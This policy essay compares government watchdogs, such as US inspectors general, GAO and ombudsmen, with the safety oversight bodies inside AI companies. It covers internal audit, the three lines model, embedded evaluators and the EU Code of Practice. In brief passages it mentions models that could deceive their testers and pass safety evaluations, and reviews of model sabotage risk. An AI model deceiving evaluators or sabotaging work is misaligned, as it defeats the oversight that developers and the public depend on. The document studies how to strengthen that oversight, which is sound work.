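# Government Watchdog Design as a Model for Safety Oversight Inside AI Companies

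## Government watchdogs and the oversight bodies inside AI companies

A watchdog examines an organisation and reports on it without running it. Governments have long placed watchdogs inside or beside their own departments. Inspectors general (IGs) audit and investigate the agency that houses their office. An audit office examines the whole government and reports to the legislature. An ombudsman looks into complaints from people who believe a public body has wronged them.

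Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have oversight bodies too, though most are only a few years old. These bodies test models for dangerous capabilities, advise on releases and check whether the company follows its safety framework, its published rules for how it will test models and respond when they reach dangerous capabilities. Most of their members work for the company or sit on its board. Whether the design of government watchdogs could strengthen these bodies depends on the details of both, starting with who appoints them and what they can do with their findings.

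### Inspectors general

The American inspector general (IG) system grew out of failures at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where by 1976 congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weaknesses in the department's own audit and investigation units. A House committee proposed putting those units under one official who would report directly to the secretary and have "no program operating responsibilities", as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) recounts. Congress created the post on that model. The Inspector General Act of 1978 then set up 12 IGs across the government, and by July 2026 there were 70.

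These are statutory IGs, whose offices are created by law and who report both to the head of the agency and to Congress. (A military IG is an officer who inspects and investigates for a commander and answers to that commander.) The president appoints the IGs of the 33 larger departments and agencies, with the Senate's consent. Agency heads appoint the IGs of 30 smaller bodies, and separate laws govern the other seven. For the larger agencies, the U.S. Code requires the president to choose IGs without regard to party and solely for their integrity and demonstrated ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. It places the IG under the "general supervision" of the agency head but forbids the head to stop an audit or investigation. The Congressional Research Service notes an exception, in some cases, for national security.

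An inquiry can begin because a law requires it, because Congress or the president asks for it, or because the inspector general (IG) has seen something worrying. Agency employees can also bring complaints. The U.S. Code entitles the IG to timely access to all agency records that bear on the programmes under review. The IG can also issue subpoenas, which a court will enforce, but only to people and companies outside the federal government. If the agency unreasonably refuses a request, the IG's first recourse is to report the refusal to the agency head.

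An IG's audit ends in recommendations. The agency head has six months to decide what to do about each one and 12 months from the report to finish acting on that decision. The law sets no penalty for missing a deadline, but the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report to Congress until the agency has dealt with it. Investigations of individuals have more direct consequences, since they can lead to prosecution or dismissal.

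According to the Congressional Research Service, the IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs examined how long veterans waited for medical care in three ways. It audited waiting times across a regional network of facilities, inspected access and quality of care at a single facility, and investigated an allegation that employees at one facility had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals. The audit and the inspection assessed how well a programme worked, while the investigation examined what particular people had done.

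### Audit offices and ombudsmen

Congress founded the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US audit office, in 1921 to be "independent of the executive departments" whose books it would examine (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2007). GAO is part of the legislative branch. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the government ethics group CREW, describes its work as fact-based investigation at Congress's request. Federal law entitles GAO to agency records, and its head, the comptroller general, can sue an agency that withholds them.

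The president nevertheless helps choose that head. When the post falls vacant, a congressional commission recommends at least three candidates, the president picks a nominee, and the Senate votes on whether to confirm the nominee for a single 15-year term. R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* calls this an incongruous role for the executive branch, since the office exists to audit it. In November 2026, members of Congress had 24 hours to find candidates, whereas the previous search had taken a commission more than a year (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). Top Democrats called the process a sham. President Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy at the White House budget office, and the nomination was still before the Senate on 24 November (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

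In a dispute the same month, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins rebuffed a GAO review of her department's plans to relocate employees and attacked its findings as partisan, Government Executive reported. The outlet said the planning behind the moves remained "unknown". GAO could put that on the record for Congress, but it had no power to halt the relocations.

An ombudsman's work starts with a person who has a grievance. Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman in 1809, and many countries have since copied the office. In the United Kingdom, the monarch appoints the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman on the recommendation of the House of Commons. The ombudsman can investigate a government department only after a member of Parliament refers a complaint, but can then compel witnesses and documents much as a high court judge can. The ombudsman issues a finding and recommends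 a remedy. If the department refuses the remedy, the ombudsman can lay a report before Parliament.

In March 2024 the ombudsman proposed compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each for women born in the 1950s, because the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to them about the rise in their state pension age. That December the government accepted that the department had been at fault and apologised, but declined to pay.

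None of the watchdogs in these cases could order the body it examined to change what it was doing. This limit is deliberate, because a watchdog that ran a programme would be auditing its own decisions. The Senate committee behind the 1978 act saw an "inherent conflict of interest" even in having auditors work under the person whose programmes they audit. The watchdog therefore examines and reports, and leaves action to the agency head, the legislature, a prosecutor or, through elections and the press, the public.

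### The bodies inside an AI company

An AI company usually first learns about the dangers of its models from its safety research team. The team studies how models go wrong, builds safeguards, and designs tests of whether, for example, a model would help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people supervising it. This work is part of how the company makes a model, and the team normally reports up the same management chain as the people who train it.

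Before a release, an internal review group reads the test results and advises executives on whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's safety framework at the time, a Safety Advisory Group of staff made recommendations and the company's leaders decided. Internal reviewers can also examine a company's public statements about risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined part of a risk report that Anthropic had published about its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review of that report among its evidence.

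Most large companies have an internal audit function. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines it as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, typically to its audit committee. Internal auditors would therefore assess whether the company's whole procedure for checking models works and whether staff follow it, which is different from an engineer checking a colleague's model.

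A board safety committee is a group of directors assigned to oversee safety. OpenAI has had one, the Safety and Security Committee, since 2024. Directors do not run the company from day to day, so the committee depends heavily on information from executives, staff and auditors.

The newest of these bodies is the embedded evaluator, a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company to assess its models and practices. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Earlier external evaluators did not work inside the company in this way. In October the company began giving similar access to a team from METR,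 according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact the report before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

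### The three lines model

Many large companies organize their oversight bodies using the three lines model, which divides up responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second line provides them with expertise and also monitors and challenges them. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. In a bank, a trading desk would be in the first line, and the risk department that monitors its limits would be in the second. Internal auditors would test whether the limits work. The board is above all three lines, and outside auditors and regulators provide further checks.

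The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the standard version of the model. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) describes how an AI company might apply it. He traces the first explicit mention to about 2003 and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no sign in 2023 that the big technology companies had adopted the model, though all of them seemed to have an internal audit function. Based on public information, the smaller AI laboratories had not adopted it either.

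His sample organisation chart puts research teams in the first line, including one under a head of alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend). A safety research team belongs in the first line when it builds safeguards and in the second when it tests other teams' models and disputes those teams' conclusions. One team may well do both. The internal review group belongs in the second line because it challenges the developers but advises the executives who decide on release. Internal audit is the third line by definition. The board safety committee is outside the three lines because it is part of the board, to which they report.

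Embedded evaluators are harder to place. Accenture and METR are separate organisations, so the model would class them as outside assurance providers, but their people work within the company. Even before embedding began, whether such evaluators counted as external depended on the definition. Schuett treats an audit as external if the auditor is not part of the organisation, but he also mentions a scheme based on whether the auditor has a contract with the company, which would make METR internal. Among the government bodies, a statutory IG most resembles internal audit and GAO an external auditor. The ombudsman has no obvious place because the model makes no specific provision for complaints from the public.

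Schuett reviews several criticisms of the model. Arndorfer and Minto, writing about financial institutions in 2015, argued that first-line staff often have incentives to put profit ahead of caution, and that second-line staff may be too close to them, or know too little, to push back. Other critics warn that second-line staff may see only what first-line staff choose to show them, or that layers of checking create a false sense of security because everyone assumes that someone else is in charge. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Nobody can run a randomised trial on the structure of companies, and firms apply the model in such different ways that they are difficult to compare. He still finds it plausible that the model can work, and expects the result to depend mostly on how a company implements it.

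### Features of watchdog design

The three lines model describes a body's position within a company, but two bodies in the same position can have very different powers. Much of that difference comes from nine design features.

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Dual reporting | A duty and right to report to the head of the organisation and also to a second body that the head does not control |
| Protection from dismissal and defunding | Limits on anyone's power to remove the watchdog or cut its budget because of what it finds |
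| Guaranteed access | A right to see records, use systems and question staff that does not depend on the organisation's consent each time |
| Right to publish and to escalate | The power to release findings, or take them to a higher authority, even if the organisation objects |
| Outside recipient | A body beyond the organisation that receives the watchdog's reports and can act on them |
| Confidential complaints | A channel for employees to disclose problems without revealing their identity to managers or suffering reprisals |
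| Scope of judgement | The choice between checking compliance with set rules and judging systemic risk, the danger that arises from how a whole organisation or technology works |
| Expertise and independence | Staff who understand the work they examine, with pay and careers that do not depend on the organisation |
| Timing and release veto | The choice between auditing after the fact and holding a release veto, the power to stop a model's deployment |

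## The argument for copying government watchdogs, and the evidence that they work

The case for giving AI companies watchdogs of the governmental kind is an argument by analogy, with three premises:

1. An AI company's board and the public have the same problem as a legislature: the executives they need to judge control the information they need to judge them by.
2. Certain design features, such as dual reporting and protection from dismissal, ease that problem in government.
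3. A company can reproduce those features, or the conditions they depend on.

Governments and AI companies both have the information problem. There is decent evidence that watchdogs help with it in government, though most of that evidence concerns money and much of it comes from the watchdogs themselves. The greatest doubt is whether a company can reproduce the conditions watchdogs have in government.

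### Who controls the information

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more. Schuett applies the idea to company boards. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but they are briefed by executives who may tell them only what they seem to want to hear. Congress is in much the same position when it asks a department how a programme is going.

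His remedy is to give the board a second source of information. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

Schuett uses OpenAI as a cautionary example. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them. Some of them then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett adds that many details are not public and that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. The directors could remove the chief executive by a simple vote, which Congress cannot do to an agency head, but their decision still did not last, which suggests that a lack of information was not their only problem.

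The public knows less than the board does and relies heavily on what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision. This would make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

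The analogy is weaker here. Voters elect the legislature, so a watchdog that informs Congress is informing the public's representatives, but the public does not choose a company's directors, whose duties run mainly to the company. Schuett mentions a partial exception at Anthropic, where a separate trust can elect and remove some of the directors. An auditor who reports only to the board could therefore give it the information it needs without making the public any better informed.

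### What the watchdogs claim to save

The usual evidence that IGs work is a ratio of money saved to money spent. CIGIE, the council of federal IGs, adds up the figures for all of them. According to its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal year 2025, about 13,800 employees on a combined budget of $3.9 billion identified $65.6 billion in "potential savings", or roughly $17 for every dollar spent.

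These savings are only potential, because the total includes money that the government may never save or collect. About $22.9 billion of it comes from recommendations that agencies put funds to better use, and another $22.1 billion is spending that auditors questioned. An agency can reject such a recommendation in whole or in part, and the sum stays in the total. The remaining $20.6 billion came from investigations. It includes fines, restitution, settlements, forfeitures and voluntary repayments, and it counts money that courts ordered people to pay, whether or not they had paid it. Counting only the investigations would lower the return to about $5 per dollar.

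The total also varies widely from year to year. CIGIE's three categories add up to $40.8 billion for 2019 and $93.1 billion for 2023. All of the increase came from the "better use" category, which rose from $14.6 billion to $74.6 billion while the other two fell. A few very large recommendations are a likelier explanation than IGs becoming twice as effective in four years.

Individual offices differ just as much. The Defense Department's IG returned $8 per dollar in fiscal year 2025, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025), while the Veterans Affairs IG claimed $28 for the first half of the same year on its podcast, *Veteran Oversight Now*. *Rating Watchdogs*, by the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how a news outlet questioned the productivity of the health department's IG after its ratio fell from $8 in 2014 to $5. But a ratio can also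 fall because there is less waste to find.

GAO has stricter rules for claiming financial benefits. Its *Performance and Accountability Report* puts those benefits at $62.7 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, a return of $68 per dollar, and the average return over ten years at $116 per dollar. Before claiming a benefit, staff must document a cause-and-effect link to GAO's work and show that Congress or the agency has substantially completed the action that produces it. They subtract the cost of the action and generally claim no more than five years of savings. Most of the estimates come from outside GAO, typically from the agency concerned, a congressional committee or the Congressional Budget Office.

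Even so, one item made up more than a quarter of the 2025 total. In 2021, GAO recommended better oversight of pandemic loans to small businesses, and the Small Business Administration responded with automated screening and checks against tax records. GAO credits those controls with preventing $16.6 billion in ineligible or fraudulent loans. But the agency might have tightened its checks anyway, and a documented link between a recommendation and a change does not show how much of the change the recommendation caused.

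A smaller case shows more clearly how a report leads to a result. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had begun building the first of a new class of frigates before finishing the design, which delayed the first six ships. That July it gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether buying a seventh in 2025 was feasible. GAO had no power over the Navy, but Congress controlled the Navy's budget, and it then cut the programme's funding by the price of one ship, just over $1 billion.

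### Recommendations adopted, and what outside researchers found

GAO reports that agencies and Congress had implemented 77% of its past recommendations in fiscal year 2025, short of the 80% target. This figure isn't comparable with earlier ones, because GAO now allows five years for a recommendation to take effect instead of four. Under the four-year measure, the rate was between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023, then fell to 70% in 2024. GAO attributes the drop to problems becoming more complex and often involving several agencies.

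The agencies GAO examines adopt most of its recommendations, but slowly. The adoption rate is an imperfect measure of success because a watchdog can raise it by recommending easy changes. GAO tries to counter this by marking some recommendations as priorities and writing to department heads about them. It sent 31 such letters in 2025.

Some of what IGs achieve has no dollar value. CIGIE counted 3,957 successful prosecutions and 3,091 personnel actions in 2025. It also describes an inquiry at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, after news articles in 2023 alleged a toxic and sexualised workplace there. The corporation's IG assembled auditors, investigators and lawyers, who reported that certain senior officials had themselves behaved inappropriately. None of the five officials they examined still works there. Journalists raised the problem first, but the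 IG could establish what particular people had done.

Independent studies are scarcer. *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness* (Hudak and Wallack, 2016), published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that almost every IG office had a positive return on investment. It also compared the returns with three measures of political influence in the agency, and found that IGs were less effective where that influence was greater. In one case, at the Department of Homeland Security, a politically minded chief of the IG's office interfered with an investigation of alleged misconduct in the Secret Service.

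This is the most direct support for the second premise because it connects performance with independence, but it is still a correlation. Hudak and Wallack chose return on investment because it was the most quantifiable measure available, so their results have the counting problems described above. Agencies also differ in how much recoverable money passes through them. Comparing IG offices with one another also cannot show what an agency would have lost without an IG office.

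Schuett cites similar research on companies, including studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and one by Steinbart and colleagues (2012) which found that internal audits of information technology can improve security. These findings may only reflect that well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

None of these studies tests whether a watchdog prevents rare disasters, which would be the main purpose of one at an AI company. The closest figure from GAO is its count of 1,295 benefits in 2025 that it could not express in dollars, 48% of which concerned public safety and security. That count gives a minor procedural fix the same weight as an averted catastrophe.

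### What differs in a company

An IG has legal backing and a legislature that reads the office's reports, but an AI company's safety team ordinarily has neither, and the company that created the team can reorganise or close it. Schuett points out that no law requires frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, to have an internal audit function, and that the EU's AI Act has no rules on the subject. California's SB-53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The act gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but the duty to publish a framework does not itself protect the people who check it.

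Those people are usually employees. In most of the United States, employment is at will, so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that is not specifically illegal. A board can give its head of audit better terms by contract, but it can also change its mind.

A subtler difference is money. Civil servants lose no money by delaying a programme. At an AI company, researchers and engineers have strong incentives to release models quickly, and Schuett warns that they may play down worrying test results without realising it. Owning shares in the company adds to the pressure, because reviewers lose money if a finding delays an important product. The company could in principle fix this by paying reviewers in cash instead of shares, but it would have to treat them differently from their colleagues.

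A watchdog can work on secret material if somebody outside the organisation is cleared to hear the findings and able to act on them. GAO, for example, reviews highly classified weapons programmes and briefs the congressional defence committees on them orally. It credits one such assessment with about $4 billion in savings. AI companies need to keep their training methods from rivals, but the lack of a similar outside recipient is a bigger obstacle to oversight than secrecy.

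The time allowed for acting on government audits is also long compared with AI release cycles. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. An AI company on that schedule would release three more models in the 12 months that a federal agency has to act on an IG's audit, and 16 in the five years that GAO allows for its recommendations.

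One difference favors the company. Its board can order a change in an afternoon, whereas Congress has to pass a law or a budget. A company watchdog might therefore see faster results than any IG, but only if the board wants to hear from it.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

The most developed proposals start from internal audit, which has the advantage that large companies already know how to run it. Schuett argues that it would help a frontier developer in three ways.

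Internal auditors could help mainly by finding risk management practices that do not work. For example, a company may not have run the right tests for dangerous capabilities, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people who built the model often run the tests. Most tests also look only at how a model behaves, so a model capable of deceiving its testers could pass. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could hire outside hackers to probe security. They could also attend meetings, interview people and read documents to check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance. Schuett thinks this last check is especially necessary because a framework may call for a pause, which is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards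 are adequate.

The auditors would also give the board an independent source of information. They could be a contact point for employees with concerns, though Schuett concedes that internal auditors do not typically play that role.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction. Executives and senior researchers may find it bureaucratic, or resist it for fear of what it will uncover. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett guesses that auditors would have found flaws in some of its methods and might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could be in a company's own interest, noting that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

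Management can also capture internal audit. Auditors are formally independent of senior executives, but executives find informal ways to influence them, and Schuett describes staying independent as a continual struggle for every audit team. He proposes adding outside auditors and testers. That is sensible, but it implies that internal audit cannot guarantee the independence that makes its reports worth having.

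The last limit is the auditors themselves, because an audit is only as good as their ability and willingness to spot bad practices. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so companies would have to teach auditors about AI and AI specialists about auditing. There was also no established method for them to learn, because the field had not agreed on what good practice was.

Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but that developers should not "grade their own homework" indefinitely and that regulators may eventually need to require the function. His reasoning is persuasive but limited, because it draws on experience in other industries. He had no example at a frontier developer to study.

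### Scope, sourcing, frequency and access

Schuett left open how a company would set up such a function. Gomez and colleagues address this question, starting with what the auditors should examine, where they distinguish three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are valid and safeguards block harmful outputs | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards | High |
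| System | Whether access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make release decisions, with the right information | Slowest | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest and the easiest to do badly. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. It had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read only the documents would have been reassured. Auditing all three levels together gives the most reliable picture but costs the most.

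A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the organisation and work within its security, but outsiders may not believe them, and engineers who move into audit may have to review controls they recently designed. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive material with it, and the firm may be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal head of audit runs the function and brings in specialists for particular jobs. The arrangement can also change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

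The weak point of this mixture is that the head of audit, who works for the company, may decide how much the specialists see. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the approach with METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the underlying evidence directly. That may have been a reasonable compromise, but it meant that METR's conclusion depended on the quality of Anthropic's answers.

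In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits as a baseline, particularly for governance, and audit the riskiest areas more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. A rapid review of a single issue takes six to eight weeks, so it could fit between two releases. Automated checks could monitor access logs and similar records continuously, but someone would have to audit those checks too. More frequent audits also take time from the safety staff whose work they examine.

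The last choice is what information auditors can access. Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. Gomez and colleagues sort that information into four kinds: organisation charts and board minutes; written procedures; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as system logs and the model itself. Each kind is more sensitive and more revealing than the one before. Without interviews and incident records, an auditor can tell whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, written procedures existed, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

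For technical material, the paper recommends restricting access rather than refusing it, using measures such as secure rooms, monitored sessions and time limits. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, restricted access to the written reasoning that some OpenAI models produce before they answer. If a company refuses even restricted access, auditors should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker professional opinion, and explain what they could not check. This is perhaps the paper's most useful rule, because it makes a refusal visible to the board.

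### The European assurance duty, and what companies have done

The closest thing to an official requirement is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Commission released the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act.

Companies that sign the Code commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. Some executives own the risk and manage it. At least one other executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors them. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees all of this work. Somebody must also give the board or a similar body "assurance", meaning an informed opinion on whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing the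 risk are adequate. This arrangement closely resembles the three lines model but uses different names.

A company can satisfy the assurance duty by assigning it to a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent" and by outside assurance "as appropriate". The general list of who should hold responsibilities includes internal assurance providers only "if available", and the board of a smaller firm can periodically assess the processes itself. The board must also oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A determined company could build a strong audit function under this wording, but a sub-committee and some consultants would probably be enough to comply.

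There is little evidence that any frontier developer has built such a watchdog. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, scored five of them on whether an internal audit function was involved in governing AI. One company got 25% and the other four got zero. That December, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero for the involvement of internal audit. They found that only Anthropic's described anything like an executive risk officer. They graded only documents, so a company could have had internal auditors whom its framework did not mention. The big technology companies seem to have internal auditors already, but it is unclear whether those auditors examine the risks of AI models. Gomez and colleagues found that developers commissioned outside tests of particular models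 and obtained security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone checked the wider organisation or its compliance with its own safety framework.

Little had changed at at least one leading developer by the following summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and establish an independent audit. The index also reported that it was still unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

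## Reporting lines: answering to one superior or to two

Most safety bodies inside AI companies answer to the executives whose decisions they review. Dual reporting gives a watchdog a second superior that the head of the organisation does not control, such as a legislature or a board of directors.

Dual reporting is separate from independence, which is the freedom to choose what to examine and to reach one's own conclusions. If a chief executive hires a consultant and promises not to interfere, the consultant is independent, but nobody else will learn of the findings if they go only to the chief executive. A safety manager who copies the board on every memo reports to two superiors but isn't independent if the chief executive decides what the memos cover. The board might then never learn what it most needs to know.

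### What the law gives a statutory IG

Statutory IGs report to both the agency head and Congress, and they are largely independent. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* requires an IG to keep both "fully and currently informed" about problems in the agency's programmes and progress in fixing them. The head may delegate supervision of the IG only to the deputy, so the people who run the programmes do not manage the person who audits them. Neither the head nor the deputy can usually stop an IG's audit, investigation or subpoena.

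Much of what Congress receives from an IG goes through the agency head first. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IG gives the head a semiannual report by the end of April and October, and the head has 30 days to pass it to the congressional committees. The IG must report a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the head at once, and the head must send that report to Congress within seven calendar days. The head may add comments to the semiannual report but may not alter either document. This routing lets the head start fixing a problem before Congress asks about it, and makes it hard for the head to claim later not to have known.

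### When the head can stop an audit

Congress made exceptions for some agencies. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department of Defense* puts that IG under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for work that requires sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, other units' criminal investigations related to national security, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can stop such an audit or deny the IG access to the information if the secretary decides that national security requires it.

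When the secretary uses this power, the IG must tell the congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must give them reasons within another 30 days. The exception reduces the IG's independence but leaves the second reporting line, to Congress, in place.

GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists seven agencies whose heads had the power to prohibit some of their inspector general's work: Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security, Justice, the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve and the CIA. Some grounds go well beyond military secrets. The Treasury Secretary, for example, can stop an audit to protect policy discussions whose disclosure could move markets. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Energy Secretary, who was not on GAO's list, can also withhold nuclear and intelligence information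 from the department's inspector general.

The IG offices told GAO that only one agency head had ever used the power. In January 1998 the Attorney General ordered the Justice Department's IG to hold back a report on how the department had handled allegations linking the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contras and crack cocaine. She said publication would expose an ongoing drug investigation. The IG notified Congress the same day. She lifted the order in July, after the investigation had ended, and the IG published the report unchanged eight days later.

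Agency heads had used their power to stop an audit only once by 2009. This suggests that they find it awkward to use, though an IG may also avoid proposing an audit that the head could stop. An AI company could copy the arrangement fairly easily. It could let its chief executive block an inquiry to protect trade secrets, but require the auditor to report the block to the board and the chief executive to explain it.

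### IGs who serve a commander

A military IG has one superior. The law establishes IGs for the Army, Navy and Air Force, but the Congressional Research Service leaves them out of its count of 70 IGs because their structure and authorities "differ significantly" from those of the others. Other military IGs serve on the staffs of individual commanders, who direct their investigations and receive the results. One U.S. Army IG office describes itself as "an extension of the Commanding General" and its IGs as the commander's confidential advisers and fact-finders. Its IGs also help soldiers with problems.

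The first argument for this arrangement is that it encourages candour. A commander who suspects that a unit has falsified its training records can send the IG to look without first considering how the findings will sound at a congressional hearing. The findings also go straight to the person who can act on them. An updated Army regulation went further, requiring IGs to forward allegations to commanders for the command to resolve. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Inspector General releases updated regulation and guides* called this one of the regulation's two most significant changes. Commanders may also trust an IG who shares their goals and knows the unit, and so ask for help earlier. These benefits are plausible, but the Army's descriptions of its own IGs are better evidence of its intentions than of how well the system works.

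The model runs into difficulty when the commander is the problem. A higher commander can send a different inspector general, but this works only if there is someone higher up.

Some former IGs distrust watchdogs that work inside the organisation they oversee. Ryan Sweazey was IG for an Air Force wing from 2013 to 2016, and says he later suffered reprisals for reporting hostility and discrimination at the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The War Horse, a military news outlet, the foundation he started wants every IG's office to be independent of, and physically separate from, the department it oversees. Sweazey cites a finding that investigators substantiated only 2.4% of whistleblowers' reprisal complaints. That figure does not show how many of the other complaints were true, but it helps explain why a service member might hesitate to complain.

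### Both models at the Defense Department

The Defense Department (also called the Department of War, or DoW, since September 2025) has both kinds of IG. Its statutory IG oversees the whole department, and the law bars any member of the armed forces, active or reserve, from the post. The DoW Office of Inspector General says its duties include investigating misconduct by senior officials, retaliation against whistleblowers, and attempts to stop service members from contacting Congress or an IG. The chain of command may be unable to judge itself fairly in such cases.

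The statutory model faced a severe test in 2025. President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general in January (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared details of strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The inspector general's office still opened a review of his conduct (Shane, April 2025, *Watchdog to investigate Hegseth's sharing of airstrike info on Signal*). It did so at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Wichita Liberty's *Summary and Explanation of the DoD Inspector General Report (DODIG-2026-021)*.

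In July, Hegseth's chief spokesman called the inspector general's review a "sham" and "a political witch hunt" (Flaherty and Martinez, 2025, *Hegseth aide berates 'sham' review by IG office of secretary's Signal chat*). The inspector general's report, released in December, concluded that Hegseth had put American personnel at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats call for Hegseth to resign*. The public received an unclassified version, and at least one senator had read the classified one.

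An IG who answered only to Hegseth could not have investigated him unless Hegseth ordered it. Because the review concerned strike plans, Hegseth could arguably have stopped it under the national security exception, but that would have required formal notice to Congress. Despite the report and Democrats' calls for his resignation, he was still secretary ten months later. But the second reporting line did give Congress an official account of his conduct that he had not approved.

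By the time the report came out, Hegseth had started to change the IG system. In a September 2025 speech to senior officers, he said complainers had "weaponized" the process and promised "no more anonymous complaints", according to Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025). He also sent the secretaries of the military departments a memo on IG reform, as House Oversight Democrats noted in a letter to him.

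The Daily Herald reported that the memo instructed IGs to identify everyone who complained and to dismiss complaints they considered "non-credible". According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it also covered complaints that arrived more than a year after the event or lacked new evidence, and it called for tracking people who complained repeatedly. IGs would have a week to evaluate a complaint and would have to give the person under review an update every 14 days. Current and former officials quoted by ThePrint, an Indian news site, objected that a week was often too short and that the updates could reveal evidence to the person under investigation.

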